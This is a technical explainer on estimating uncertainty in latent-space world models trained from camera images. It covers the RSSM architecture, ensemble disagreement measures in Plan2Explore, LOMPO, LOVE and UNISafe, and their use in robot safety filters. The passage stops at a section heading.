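# Uncertainty estimation in latent-space world models trained from pixels

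## What is a latent world model, and what can be uncertain in it?

A world model is a learned model that predicts the observations and rewards that follow from an agent's actions. *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), traces the term to an early control system of Schmidhuber's, in which an extra module learned to predict future inputs from earlier inputs and actions. A robot with such a model can predict the result of an action before taking it. When the observations are camera images, the model usually compresses each image into a vector, called the latent state, and predicts the next vector instead of the next image. Uncertainty estimation gives each prediction a number that should be higher when the prediction is less reliable.

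In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) studied a task where uncertainty estimates matter. A robot arm pulled blocks from a Jenga tower, using a wrist camera and an external camera. They trained a world model on 720 recorded attempts, 90 of them failures. They then used the model to build a safety filter, a program that checks each action a human operator proposes and takes over if the predicted outcome is unsafe. A tower can fall in far more ways than the 90 recorded failures show. When the operator made movements unlike the recorded ones, a filter with no uncertainty signal rated them safe and let them through, and the attempt failed.

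The same work shows such a prediction in a simpler experiment, where a simulated car had to avoid a rectangular region that no training run had entered. When the predicted car entered the region, the next predicted image showed it in a safe spot elsewhere. The image looked ordinary, and any safety estimate based on it would overstate how safe the car was.

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, use the phrase "confidently wrong" for a worse failure, in which an uncertainty signal is present but stays low. In their experiment, a robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin while its world model received camera images ten steps old, about two-thirds of a second at the robot's control rate. Several predictors of the next latent state agreed with one another, even though the model's prediction error stayed high throughout.

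### One time step, from memory to reward

Both arms ran a version of Dreamer, whose core is the recurrent state-space model, or RSSM. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, introduced it for an agent called PlaNet. PlaNet evaluates thousands of candidate action sequences at every time step, and the RSSM lets it do so without drawing a single image. In the notation of DreamerV3, the version that Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe, with $o_t$ for the image and $a_t$ for the action, one step runs as follows:

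$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{memory:} \quad & h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) \\
\text{prior:} \quad & \hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t) \\
\text{encoder (posterior):} \quad & z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t) \\
\text{decoder:} \quad & \hat o_t \sim p(\hat o_t \mid h_t, z_t) \\
\text{reward head:} \quad & \hat r_t \sim p(\hat r_t \mid h_t, z_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

Suppose the gripper has just started to pull a block. The memory network takes the previous memory, the previous random part of the latent state and the pulling action, and computes a new memory $h_t$. This update is deterministic and happens before the new image comes in. The model then uses $h_t$ alone to produce the prior, a distribution over the new random part $z_t$. The memory update and the prior together make up the transition model.

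When the camera image arrives, the encoder combines it with $h_t$ to produce the posterior, a second distribution over $z_t$. The model samples $z_t$ from the posterior, and the pair $(h_t, z_t)$ is the latent state. The decoder reconstructs the image from this state, and the reward head predicts the reward from it. DreamerV3 also has a head that predicts whether the episode continues, and safety filters add a failure head that classifies latent states as safe or unsafe. None of these heads receives the image itself, so they cannot use it to correct an error in the latent state.

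PlaNet splits the state into a deterministic part and a random part because each has a weakness on its own. With a purely deterministic transition, the model cannot represent several possible futures, and a planner can easily exploit its inaccuracies. With a purely random transition, the model has trouble carrying information over many steps. In principle it could learn to remember by setting some of its variances to zero, but the PlaNet paper notes that the optimisation may not find that solution. Hafner and colleagues also made all information from the image pass through the sampled $z_t$, so that there is no deterministic shortcut from input to reconstruction.

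### What the training objective rewards

Training maximises, over recorded sequences, a lower bound on the probability that the model assigns to the data:

$$
\sum_t \; \mathbb{E}_q\big[\ln p(o_t \mid h_t, z_t) + \ln p(r_t \mid h_t, z_t)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_q\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)\,\|\,p(z_t \mid h_t)\big)\big]
$$

The first part of the training objective consists of the reconstruction term and the reward prediction term. The reconstruction term favors latent states from which the decoder can reproduce the image. In PlaNet, it reduces to squared error over the pixels, so a large patch of background can contribute more to the loss than a small object that the task depends on.

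The second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when the prior and posterior are identical. Subtracting it rewards the model when the prior, forecast before the image is seen, matches the posterior, which the encoder infers afterwards. The match can improve because the transition model gets better at forecasting the encoder's output, or because the encoder produces output that is easier to forecast, if necessary by leaving out whatever is hard to predict. DreamerV3 puts these two effects in separate loss terms and gives the second a tenth of the weight of the first. It also stops penalising a divergence below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), which guards against latent states that are easy to predict only because they contain almost no information.

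The objective has no term for the tower, the block or the angle of the gripper. At each step, the transition model learns to predict the output of an encoder that is still being trained, and only pixels and rewards connect the model to the outside world.

### Rollouts with images and without

While the robot is running, the encoder can use each new image to correct the latent state. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) calls a sequence of one-step predictions, each starting from an image-corrected state, a posterior-informed rollout. In an imagined rollout, which the paper calls a prior rollout, the model repeatedly samples $\hat z_t$ from the prior and feeds it back into the memory, without using the encoder after the first step.

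Dreamer learns its behaviour from imagined rollouts. DreamerV3 starts from recorded situations and produces trajectories 16 steps long, and the policy trains on the rewards that the reward head assigns to them. The model can also predict further ahead. In one demonstration, Hafner and colleagues gave DreamerV3 five images and a list of actions, and it predicted the next 45 frames of a maze and of a four-legged robot.

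The training objective scores the transition model on single steps, each from a state the encoder has just corrected. A model with perfect one-step predictions would also make perfect long ones, but when capacity is limited, the model that is best at one step is generally not the best at many. For this reason, "Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels" introduces an extra loss for multi-step predictions, though its final agent, PlaNet, does not use it. An error in an imagined rollout becomes part of the input to the next step, so later predictions may start from latent states that no encoder would have produced.

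The random part comes in two forms. PlaNet and the first Dreamer used a Gaussian, with a mean and a variance for every coordinate. DreamerV2 switched to categorical variables, each a choice among a fixed set of classes, and *MuDreamer* (2024) attributes the switch to better performance on Atari games. Berger and colleagues use 30 random coordinates in the Gaussian version and 32 variables of 32 classes each in the categorical one. A Gaussian variance can shrink towards zero, but DreamerV3 mixes 1 per cent of a uniform distribution into every categorical one, so its prior can never become fully certain. Two Gaussian means can lie close together or far apart, whereas class 5 is no nearer to class 6 than to class 30, and any measure of spread has to allow for this difference.

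PlaNet ran a new search for actions at every step. Dreamer replaced the search with a learned policy, and DreamerV3 handled more than 150 tasks with one set of hyperparameters. Among its successors, *TransDreamerV3* (2025) adds a transformer to the design, citing possible limits of the RSSM's long-term memory. Dreamer 4 first trains an image compressor, then freezes it and trains a transformer to predict its codes. *MuDreamer* does not reconstruct images, and neither do joint-embedding models such as Meta's V-JEPA 2, which predict only representations.

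### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or from information hidden from the agent, and more data of the same kind does not remove it. For example, a camera cannot show the friction between two Jenga blocks, so even with a thousand more recordings the model could not predict reliably whether a particular block will slide. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data or knowledge. If a tower leans in a direction that none of the recordings contain, the model's uncertainty about it is epistemic, and recordings of such towers would reduce it.

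The spread of an RSSM's prior represents aleatoric uncertainty, the range of outcomes the model predicts. *On Uncertainty in Deep State Space Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Becker and Neumann, 2022) shows that the way RSSMs infer past states inflates this spread. A standard RSSM has no measure of epistemic uncertainty. Its single set of weights outputs one prior, including its width, for any input, familiar or not. A narrow prior in an unfamiliar situation is therefore no evidence that the model has learned anything about that situation. The usual remedy is to train several predictors of the next latent state and measure how much they disagree.

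The model can also make errors that neither category captures well. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that its prediction can be imprecise or biased even for a transition that counts as familiar. Predictors that share the same bias will agree, so comparing them won't reveal it.

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, think more data would remove most of a world model's error. They trained a model in the style of Dreamer 4 on 200 simulated control tasks and attribute all the failures they classify to gaps in data coverage. Berger and colleagues hypothesize, but do not show, that part of the problem comes from how such latent models represent dynamics. If so, better uncertainty estimates alone would not fix it.

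### Which part is wrong, and what has changed

Hansen and Wang point out that the encoder, transition model and decoder are separate learned functions, and that each can fail by itself. In their plainest example, the encoder–decoder pair was given an unseen maze. It put the agent and the goal in the right places but drew the walls of a maze from the training data. This error occurred before any prediction, so the transition model would have started from the wrong maze.

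Peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic scale on which higher is better, measured how well the encoder and decoder reconstructed images. It was 38.3 decibels on tasks from the training set and 17.3 on unseen ones, which means the squared error was more than a hundred times as large on the unseen tasks. Fine-tuning with 50 recorded episodes per task raised the ratio on unseen tasks to between 34.7 and 37.1 decibels, depending on who or what had collected the episodes. The encoder's uncertainty was therefore epistemic, since more data greatly reduced it. But disagreement among several transition predictors that all start from the same encoded state does not directly measure that uncertainty.

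A transition model can predict the wrong next state even when the current latent state is accurate. It may ignore the action and predict whatever usually happens next, or it may predict an impossible event, such as the ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point. *MEND* (2026) defines latent hallucination as a predicted latent state that departs from the environment's true transition. This definition takes the current latent state as given, so it excludes errors in encoding the observation, such as misreading a maze.

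The decoder is prominent in published figures but less important for control. PlaNet plans without decoding images, so its plan can be sound even when the decoded image is blurred. A sharp image is also weak evidence that the plan is sound, as the maze example shows. Errors in the reward or failure head harm control more, because the agent uses those heads' predictions to choose its actions.

"Out-of-distribution" means unlike the model's training data, and the term covers at least three different changes a robot can encounter in deployment.

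The first is altered appearance, where the same objects and physics produce different pixels. *GreenWAM* (2026) presents a robot policy that predicts video together with its actions, and reports a test on 50 manipulation tasks with new backgrounds, clutter, lighting and table heights. Changing the table height alters the geometry, so the test does not isolate appearance. In the failure it shows from these scenes, the predicted scene does not match what happened. In a failure from the familiar scenes, the model correctly predicted that the blocks would end up in the wrong order, so the policy was at fault. When only appearance changes, the encoder is the part at risk of error, because the transition model would still be right if it received the right latent state.

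In an unvisited situation, the camera works as before and the physics is unchanged, but the training data lack that combination of state and action. The Jenga movements and the car's forbidden rectangle are examples. The transition model has to extrapolate, and often the encoder does too, because a tower in mid-collapse also looks new. Seo and colleagues confine their method to this case by assuming that no visual distractions or unknown disturbances occur during operation.

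When the physics changes, a scene may look familiar but behave differently. Cao and Bansal trained a model on 1,500 drives of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moves 1.5 times as fast. The car's position, heading and steering command can all be common in the training data, with only the outcome being new. At the edge of the zone, a signal computed only from the latent state and action therefore has little information about the change, apart from any trace that images of the faster motion leave in the model's memory once they arrive.

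The old images in the tomato experiment don't fit neatly into any of the three. The images and the physics were both ordinary, but each image no longer matched the moment it was paired with.

### When the model defines what it predicts

Uncertainty estimation by disagreement developed alongside models of physical state, which take positions, angles and velocities as input and predict the same quantities one step later. These quantities have a fixed meaning, so if two models' predictions of a hand's position differ by five centimetres, that is a distance in real space, and a measurement can show which prediction was closer.

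Latent coordinates have no meaning outside the model that produced them. If you train the same RSSM twice from different random weights, the seventh coordinate will generally represent different things in the two copies. Cao and Bansal's filter needed a bound on latent error, which they calibrated to 2.0 for their simulated arm and 4.5 for the real one. These numbers have no units, so we can't conclude anything from one being larger than the other. To compare latent predictions with physics, Berger and colleagues trained an additional decoder from latent state to body position and ran the same actions in a simulator to get the true positions. They acknowledge that the accuracy of such a decoder is limited.

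A latent world model predicts the encoder's output for the next image, whereas a model of physical state predicts a fact about the world. If the encoder gives a leaning tower the latent state of an upright one, a transition model can predict that state exactly and several predictors can agree on it. The measured latent error will then be zero for as long as the encoder repeats its mistake, even if the tower is falling.

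## How is disagreement measured in a learned latent space?

Latent disagreement is the spread among the predictions of an ensemble of models, each of which predicts the next latent state from the same current latent state and action. The members usually share an architecture and a set of training recordings, and differ only in their random initial weights and the order of their training data. In 2026, Zidan and colleagues still present latent disagreement as the practical way to estimate a world model's epistemic uncertainty.

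### Why members agree on familiar inputs

Training moves each ensemble member's prediction towards the recorded outcomes. If the loss is squared error, the best prediction for a given latent state and action is the average outcome, which is the same for every member. Members that started from different weights therefore make almost the same predictions where recordings are dense. Where there are no recordings, the loss does not directly constrain the predictions, so each member's prediction depends on its initial weights and how training changed them.

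Suppose a robot has recorded hundreds of slow, straight pulls on a Jenga block but no sideways jerks. Five ensemble members trained on this data will predict nearly the same latent state after a slow pull, but probably five different states after a jerk. Their predictions for jerks converge once they have trained on enough recorded jerks.

Randomness alone doesn't make ensemble members disagree permanently. If a block slides in half of the recordings and sticks in the other half, a member trained with a squared-error loss learns to predict a point between the two outcomes. Its error stays large however much data it gets, but with enough data all the members predict the same point. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin et al., 2020) relies on this property, because it means that disagreement eventually falls to zero even in a random environment. With few recordings,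 noisy outcomes also tend to increase disagreement, so it distinguishes noise from lack of data less reliably.

Agreement among ensemble members is weaker evidence than disagreement. Berger and colleagues note that agreement indicates a good approximation only if the members have enough capacity to represent the true dynamics. If none of them can represent a sudden collapse, they may all converge on the same smooth, wrong prediction. Ordinary training also doesn't push members' predictions apart on unseen inputs, so networks with the same architecture, data and loss may extrapolate a trend in the same direction. Different starting weights make predictions on those inputs likely to differ, but don't guarantee it.

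The number of ensemble members also affects how precisely disagreement is estimated. If the members' predictions of one coordinate were independent draws from a Gaussian, the relative standard error of the estimated variance would be $\sqrt{2/(K-1)}$ for $K$ members, or about 71 per cent for five members and 141 per cent for two. Pooling many coordinates reduces this error only to the extent that the coordinates vary independently. Most of the designs below use five members, largely because larger ensembles take more compute to train and run.

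### Plan2Explore: disagreement as a reward

Sekar and colleagues built an agent, Plan2Explore, that explores an environment without any reward and receives a task only afterwards. It starts with a few random episodes and then repeats a loop:

1. It trains an RSSM on all the images and actions recorded so far.
2. It trains five small networks, each with two hidden layers, on the same recordings.
3. It trains an exploration policy on imagined rollouts, with the disagreement of the five networks as the reward.
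4. It runs that policy in the environment and adds the new episodes to the recordings.

The five networks don't predict the whole latent state. Each takes the RSSM's current state $s_t$ and an action $a_t$, and predicts 1,024 features of the next image. The image-processing layers of the encoder compute these features before the model's memory comes in. With $\mu_k$ for the prediction of member $k$ and $\bar\mu$ for the average of all the predictions, the disagreement is

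$$
D(s_t,a_t) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\mu_k(s_t,a_t)-\bar\mu(s_t,a_t)\big)^2 .
$$

The agent pools this variance over the features and multiplies it by 10,000 to get a usable reward. Sekar and colleagues also tried ensemble members that predicted the RSSM's deterministic part, its random part, or both. Predicting image features worked best, and they suggest this is because the larger output gives the networks more parameters.

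The formula has a justification in information theory. Treat the correct weights $w$ of the predictor as unknown, and ask how much the next image's features $e_{t+1}$ would reveal about them:

$$
I(e_{t+1};w\mid s_t,a_t)=H(e_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)-H(e_{t+1}\mid w,s_t,a_t).
$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The first term is the total uncertainty about the next features, and the second is the aleatoric part, which would remain even if the weights were known. The difference is the epistemic part. Plan2Explore's members predict only a mean and assume a fixed variance, so the second term is constant and the agent only needs to maximise the first. The first term is the entropy of a mixture of Gaussians, which has no convenient closed form, so Sekar and colleagues replace it with the variance of the means, which also grows as the means move apart.

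Disagreement has a practical advantage over prediction error as an exploration reward because an agent can compute disagreement for an imagined latent state it has never reached, and plan a route there. It can compute prediction error only after seeing the outcome, when the situation is no longer new.

To test Plan2Explore, Sekar and colleagues let it explore 20 simulated control tasks for 3.5 million steps without rewards. They then supplied each task's reward function and trained a policy entirely inside the learned model. Plan2Explore scored 563.58 on average. Agents with the same world model scored 489.26 when they explored using prediction error and 342.11 when they explored with random actions. Dreamer, which received the task's rewards throughout, scored 694.77.

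Results varied considerably between tasks. Exploration by prediction error did better than Plan2Explore on eight of the 20 tasks, and random actions did better than Plan2Explore on four. About half of Plan2Explore's overall lead over prediction error comes from a single task, swinging up a pendulum (792.71 against 56.80). But Plan2Explore beat even Dreamer at making a one-legged robot hop (432.58 against 336.57).

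In a second test on eight tasks, the agents explored for one million steps and then practised each task for 150,000. Plan2Explore averaged 643.73, close to Dreamer's 700.27. A version that could seek disagreement only one step beyond the recorded states averaged 258.78, which supports the claim that it helps to plan towards disagreement more than one step ahead.

These scores measure how useful the collected data was. An exploration reward can be quite inaccurate and still lead the agent to useful data, because the agent wastes some steps on a wrong estimate and the new recordings then correct it. The scores are therefore weak evidence about whether a given level of disagreement corresponds to a given prediction error.

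### LOMPO: disagreement as a penalty

*Offline Reinforcement Learning from Images with Latent Space Models* (Rafailov, Yu and colleagues, 2020) uses disagreement to keep a policy away from unfamiliar situations. In offline learning, the agent has only a fixed set of recordings. If a policy trained on imagined rollouts finds actions for which the model wrongly predicts a high reward, no new recording will correct the mistake. The paper's algorithm, LOMPO, therefore subtracts a penalty from the imagined reward wherever its transition models disagree.

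LOMPO builds the ensemble into the RSSM. The model has one encoder, one decoder and one memory network, but several heads that each predict the prior over the random part of the latent state. At each time step during training, the algorithm picks one head at random and penalises the divergence between the posterior and that head's prior. Training takes about as much compute as it would for a single model. The heads' predictions are comparable because every head learns to predict the output of the same encoder, so their coordinates have the same meaning.

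In an imagined rollout, every head $\hat T_i$ predicts the next state, and LOMPO continues from the prediction of one of them, chosen at random. It then computes the log-likelihood that each head assigns to the chosen state $s_t$, and takes the variance:

$$
u = \operatorname{Var}_i\big(\log \hat T_i(s_t\mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1})\big),
\qquad
\tilde r = \bar r-\lambda u .
$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average predicted reward and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If all the heads have the same mean and width, they assign the same likelihood and the penalty is zero. Rafailov and colleagues chose this measure because it is sensitive to differences in the predicted widths as well as the means.

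The penalty also depends on which state the rollout samples. If two heads have equal widths but very different means, a state exactly halfway between the means has the same likelihood under both, so the penalty is zero even though the heads disagree strongly. This should average out over many sampled rollouts, but the penalty at a single step is noisy.

The theory behind the penalty is stricter than the practice. LOMPO takes over a result for models of physical state, which guarantees that a policy's return in the penalised model is a lower bound on its true return. The guarantee requires

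$$
u(s,a)\;\ge\;\frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(T(s,a),\hat T(s,a)\big),
$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $\gamma$ is the factor by which the agent discounts future rewards, and $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the true dynamics $T$ and the model $\hat T$ assign to any event. Computing that distance would require the true latent dynamics. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that they have no such quantity and use the variance as a heuristic, so the lower bound does not carry over to the algorithm they ran.

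The heuristic worked well in most of their tests. They compared LOMPO with a similar latent model that had no uncertainty penalty. Scores were scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. Some datasets contained mixed-quality behaviour ("medium-expert") and others only expert behaviour.

| Task and dataset | LOMPO | No penalty | Imitating the recordings |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Walking, medium-expert | 91.7 | 76.3 | 15.6 |
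| Walking, expert | 75.8 | 24.5 | 11.8 |
| Turning a valve, medium-expert | 100.4 | 96.2 | 27.6 |
| Flipping a pen, medium-expert | 94.6 | 0.0 | 41.8 |
| Opening a door, medium-expert | 95.7 | 0.0 | 72.2 |
| Opening a door, expert | 0.0 | 0.0 | 97.4 |

The penalty made little difference on the valve task. On the pen and door tasks, the policy performed at a near-expert level with the penalty and did not succeed at all without it. The exception was when the door recordings came only from an expert, where the policy failed even with the penalty. A penalty can steer a policy away from unfamiliar states, but the policy still needs an accurate model to learn from, and Rafailov and colleagues attribute the failure to the difficulty of learning dynamics from such narrow data.

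Rafailov and colleagues also tested LOMPO on a real robot arm, which had to close a drawer using images from one overhead camera. The model trained on 1,000 existing recordings, and the reward came from a classifier trained on 200 labelled images. In 25 attempts, the arm hooked the handle and pushed the drawer 24 times, and closed it fully 19 times. The version with no penalty never succeeded. Rafailov and colleagues suspect that the five incomplete pushes happened because the classifier labelled a slightly open drawer as closed. If so, these failures came from errors in the reward, which disagreement among transition heads does not measure.

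LOMPO's heads are the transition models used in the rollout, whereas Plan2Explore's small networks are separate from the RSSM and only approximate it. But LOMPO's heads differ only in how they predict the random part of the state. They all take the same deterministic memory as input, so an error in the memory update affects every head.

### LOVE: disagreement about returns

Uncertainty about the next latent state may be irrelevant to the task. When a simulated walker falls, a model may be unable to predict how its legs will land, but the fall earns little reward however they land. *Learning to Plan Optimistically* (Seyde, Schwarting and colleagues, 2020) therefore measures disagreement about the total future reward, or return, instead of the state.

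Their algorithm, LOVE, has five members. Each has its own transition model, reward model and value model, which estimates the reward beyond the end of the rollout. Each transition model includes its own memory and its own way of combining that memory with the image, so LOVE's members share much less than LOMPO's, though they still share the decoder and the encoder layers that process the image. The members start from different weights and receive the training batches in different orders.

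From the same starting situation, each member imagines a rollout under the current policy and computes a return $G_i$. LOVE takes the mean $\mu_G$ and standard deviation $\sigma_G$ of the five returns, and trains its exploration policy to maximise

$$
\mu_G+\beta\,\sigma_G .
$$

A positive $\beta$ makes the policy favour actions whose return might be high, even if the average estimate is modest. A negative $\beta$ would make it avoid actions with uncertain returns. LOVE starts with $\beta=0$ and adds 0.001 per episode, because early disagreement mostly reflects the random starting weights. For evaluation, Seyde and colleagues use a second policy that ignores $\sigma_G$ and maximises the mean.

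A return is measured in units of reward, so it means the same thing for every ensemble member, whatever their latent coordinates represent. This avoids part of the problem of measuring distance in a space without units. However, LOVE's signal stays low for any error that leaves the return unchanged. After 300 episodes of training, its members all predicted that a badly unbalanced walker was about to fall, but their predictions still differed in the details of the fall. Ignoring such errors is sensible for exploration but could be dangerous in a safety filter, because the reward may not reflect the hazard.

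In one experiment, a disc had to escape a trap through a passage barely wider than itself, with no reward. LOVE escaped in five of six runs, the same ensemble with $\beta=0$ in three, and Dreamer in two. Seyde and colleagues then compared the methods on twelve control tasks after 300,000 steps. On four tasks with deliberately sparse rewards, the ensemble with $\beta=0$ scored 11 per cent below LOVE on average, and a version of Dreamer with the same training settings scored 46 per cent below. On the other eight tasks, the gaps were 12 and 29 per cent.

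Most of the improvement over Dreamer thus came from having five models, whose average is less biased than a single model's prediction. The uncertainty term added less overall but helped much more on some tasks, such as cart-pole with sparse rewards, where LOVE scored 631 and the ensemble without the term ($\beta=0$) scored 192. Results also varied greatly between runs. On sparse cheetah running, LOVE scored 614 with a standard deviation of 262, and the ensemble without the uncertainty term scored 606.

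Seyde and colleagues also found that an ensemble of two members performed worse than one of five, and they warn that a small ensemble may give misleading uncertainty estimates. They tested ten members on only four tasks because of the computation required, and judged five sufficient.

### UNISafe: an ensemble outside a frozen model

Plan2Explore, LOMPO and LOVE train the ensemble while the encoder is still changing. Seo and colleagues, who built the UNISafe safety filter for the Jenga robot, instead train a Dreamer world model first and freeze it. They then run all the training recordings through it to obtain triples of latent state, action and next latent state, and fit the ensemble to these triples. They use ten ensemble members for the simulated car and five for the two block tasks.

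Each member is a network with five fully connected layers. It outputs a mean $\mu_k$ and a variance for every coordinate of the next latent state, with the variances forming a diagonal matrix $\Sigma_k$, and trains on the loss

$$
\sum_t\;(\mu_k-z_{t+1})^\top\Sigma_k^{-1}(\mu_k-z_{t+1})+\log\det\Sigma_k .
$$

The first term penalises errors in inverse proportion to the member's predicted variance, and the second prevents a huge predicted variance everywhere from being an easy way to reduce that penalty. The variance is meant to capture aleatoric uncertainty, so that the spread of the members' means reflects missing data.

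The block tasks use categorical latent states. Each variable becomes 32 numbers, one per class, so any two different classes are equally far apart. The Gaussian is still a crude fit. If a variable takes class 5 half the time and class 6 the other half, the Gaussian's mean is halfway between the two, a value that never occurs. Seo and colleagues list the Gaussian assumption among the method's limitations.

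Why not train several RSSMs, or several transition heads as LOMPO does? Seo and colleagues give four reasons:

- **Moving targets.** An RSSM learns its representation and its dynamics together, so the latent state that the members should predict keeps changing during training. This can make training unstable.
- **Distribution matching.** The transition model learns by bringing its prior close to the posterior. It does not learn by regression onto a fixed answer, and standard methods for training ensembles assume regression.
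- **Weaker representations.** LOMPO's solution is to train one randomly chosen head per step. In Seo and colleagues' experiments this produced a poorer latent space and less reliable uncertainty estimates. They also found that the RSSM's own predicted spread does not match the real randomness of the dynamics.
- **Cost.** World models are large and growing. A separate ensemble needs 2 to 4 gigabytes of graphics memory, and the robot's computer can evaluate it together with the latent state in under a tenth of a second.

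The evidence for the third reason comes from the simulated car, where Seo and colleagues could compute exactly which states were safe. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a filter's accuracy on safe states and its accuracy on unsafe states. An ensemble inside the RSSM reached 0.911, and a separate ensemble reached 0.930. Both used the same kind of measure, the variance of the means. The difference is small and comes from one simple task, and Seo and colleagues say that a detailed analysis was beyond the scope of their work.

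The same comparison shows why UNISafe scores the transition rather than the predicted state alone. When the car enters the unrecorded region, the model predicts an ordinary-looking state, so a method that checked only whether the latent state looked familiar reached just 0.778. A similar method that checked the latent state and the action together reached 0.929.

Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a separate ensemble may not capture the world model's true uncertainty. Its members learn from the encoder's outputs, but they are different networks from the transition model that produces the imagined rollouts. They could all predict the next latent state correctly where the transition model gets it wrong, so their disagreement would be low even though the transition model's prediction was bad. Berger and colleagues use the same arrangement in their tests, with five external members.

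### Turning several predictions into one number

The variance of the means does not account for the spread each member predicts. Suppose two members predict means of 0 and 2 for some coordinate. Their forecasts contradict each other if each has a predicted spread of about 0.1, but are almost identical if the spread is about 10. To distinguish these cases, Seo and colleagues use the Jensen–Rényi divergence, which is the entropy of the members' combined forecast minus the average entropy of the individual forecasts. Plan2Explore's derivation likewise subtracts aleatoric uncertainty from total uncertainty.

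They choose quadratic Rényi entropy, $H_2=-\log\int p(z)^2\,dz$, because it has an exact formula for mixtures of Gaussians. Squaring the mixture produces one integral for each pair of members, and the integral of the product of two Gaussians is known. The constants cancel, and for $K$ members the divergence is

$$
\mathrm{JRD}=-\log\Big[\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i,j}\mathfrak D_{ij}\Big]+\frac1K\sum_i\log \mathfrak D_{ii},
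$$

$$
\mathfrak D_{ij}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{|\Sigma_i+\Sigma_j|}}\exp\Big(-\tfrac12(\mu_i-\mu_j)^\top(\Sigma_i+\Sigma_j)^{-1}(\mu_i-\mu_j)\Big).
$$

$\mathfrak D_{ij}$ measures how much two forecasts overlap. The value needs no random sampling, so the robot can compute it quickly enough for control.

Suppose two members predict one coordinate with means 0 and 2, each with variance 1. The variances add to 2, so each member's overlap with itself is $1/\sqrt2\approx0.707$, and its overlap with the other is $0.707\times e^{-1}\approx0.260$. The average of the four overlaps is 0.484, so the divergence is $-\log 0.484+\log 0.707\approx0.38$.

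If both members instead have a variance of 4, the variances add to 8, each self-overlap is $1/\sqrt8\approx0.354$, and the cross-overlap is $0.354\times e^{-0.25}\approx0.275$. The average is 0.314, and the divergence is $-\log 0.314+\log 0.354\approx0.12$. The divergence has fallen by more than two thirds even though the means have not changed.

| Measure for means 0 and 2 | Both variances 1 | Both variances 4 |
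|---|---:|---:|
| Variance of the means | 1 | 1 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods, averaged over sampled states | 2.00 | 0.31 |
| Jensen–Rényi divergence | 0.38 | 0.12 |

The first two rows use a divisor of $K$. Plan2Explore's divisor of $K-1$ would make the variance of the means 2 in both columns. Like the Jensen–Rényi divergence, LOMPO's measure falls when the members predict more noise, though its value for a single sampled state may be far from the average.

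For two members with equal variance $\sigma^2$ and means a distance $\delta$ apart, the divergence simplifies to

$$
-\log\frac{1+e^{-\delta^2/(4\sigma^2)}}{2}.
$$

The divergence between two members never exceeds $\log 2\approx0.69$, however far apart their means are. For $K$ members the limit is $\log K$, or about 1.61 for five. The variance of the means is unbounded. With many coordinates, small differences add up inside the exponent. If two members differ by only a tenth of a standard deviation on each of 1,000 coordinates, the divergence is already about 0.61. Near its limit, the divergence can hardly distinguish a moderately unfamiliar transition from a completely unfamiliar one, although that distinction may not matter for a filter that only makes a yes-or-no decision.

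The quadratic version can go slightly below zero when members differ sharply in confidence. For example, two members with the same mean but variances of 1 and 100 have a divergence of about −0.09, while two identical members have a divergence of zero.

Dividing by the predicted variance helps only if that variance is reliable. It prevents false alarms on familiar but noisy transitions. On an unfamiliar input, however, the members extrapolate both the mean and the variance, and if they all predict a large variance, the divergence falls when it should rise. On the simulated car, a task that Seo and colleagues note has little randomness, the Jensen–Rényi divergence reached a balanced accuracy of 0.941, compared with 0.930 for the variance of the means. In their noisier block-pulling simulation, the filter left 28 per cent of attempts unfinished when it used the variance of the means and 8 per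 cent when it used the divergence, with similar failure rates.

### One encoder for every member

The members in all four designs depend on a single encoder, whatever the measure of disagreement. In Plan2Explore and UNISafe, they receive a latent state that the world model has already computed. In LOMPO, they also share the encoder and the memory. LOVE gives each member its own memory and its own inference of the latent state, but all five use the same 1,024 image features.

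Sharing the encoder saves computation, and in designs that compare latent predictions, it also gives the latent coordinates the same meaning for every member. LOVE compares returns, so it could in principle use a separate encoder for each member, though Seyde and colleagues did not try this. Because the members share an encoder in all of these designs, they all receive the same error when it encodes an image incorrectly.

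## Does disagreement track real error during imagined rollouts?

A world model's prediction can fail even when the encoder encodes every image correctly, because an imagined rollout may reach situations that the training recordings don't cover. Latent disagreement should rise when this happens and stay high while the prediction is wrong if an agent is to rely on it.

An imagined rollout contains no real outcomes, so researchers can't use the model alone to check whether disagreement tracks real error. In a simulator, they can execute the same actions from the same starting point and compare the predictions with the true physical state.

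### Error in one step and error since the start

The usual measures of disagreement score one step at a time, so an earlier mistake affects the score only if it has led to a state where the predictors disagree.

Yet earlier mistakes can make up most of the error in a long prediction. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) gives a bound on how errors accumulate in a latent world model. Suppose each prediction lies within a distance $\epsilon$ of the correct next latent state, and one predicted step multiplies the distance between any two latent states by at most $L$. After $k$ steps, the distance between the rollout and the correct latent state is at most

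$$
\epsilon\,(1+L+L^2+\dots+L^{k-1}).
$$

With $\epsilon=0.1$ and 47 steps, the bound is about 1 for $L=0.9$, 4.7 for $L=1$ and 87 for $L=1.1$. A perfect estimate of the one-step error would not exceed 0.1 in any of these cases.

### The "Biased Dreams" experiments

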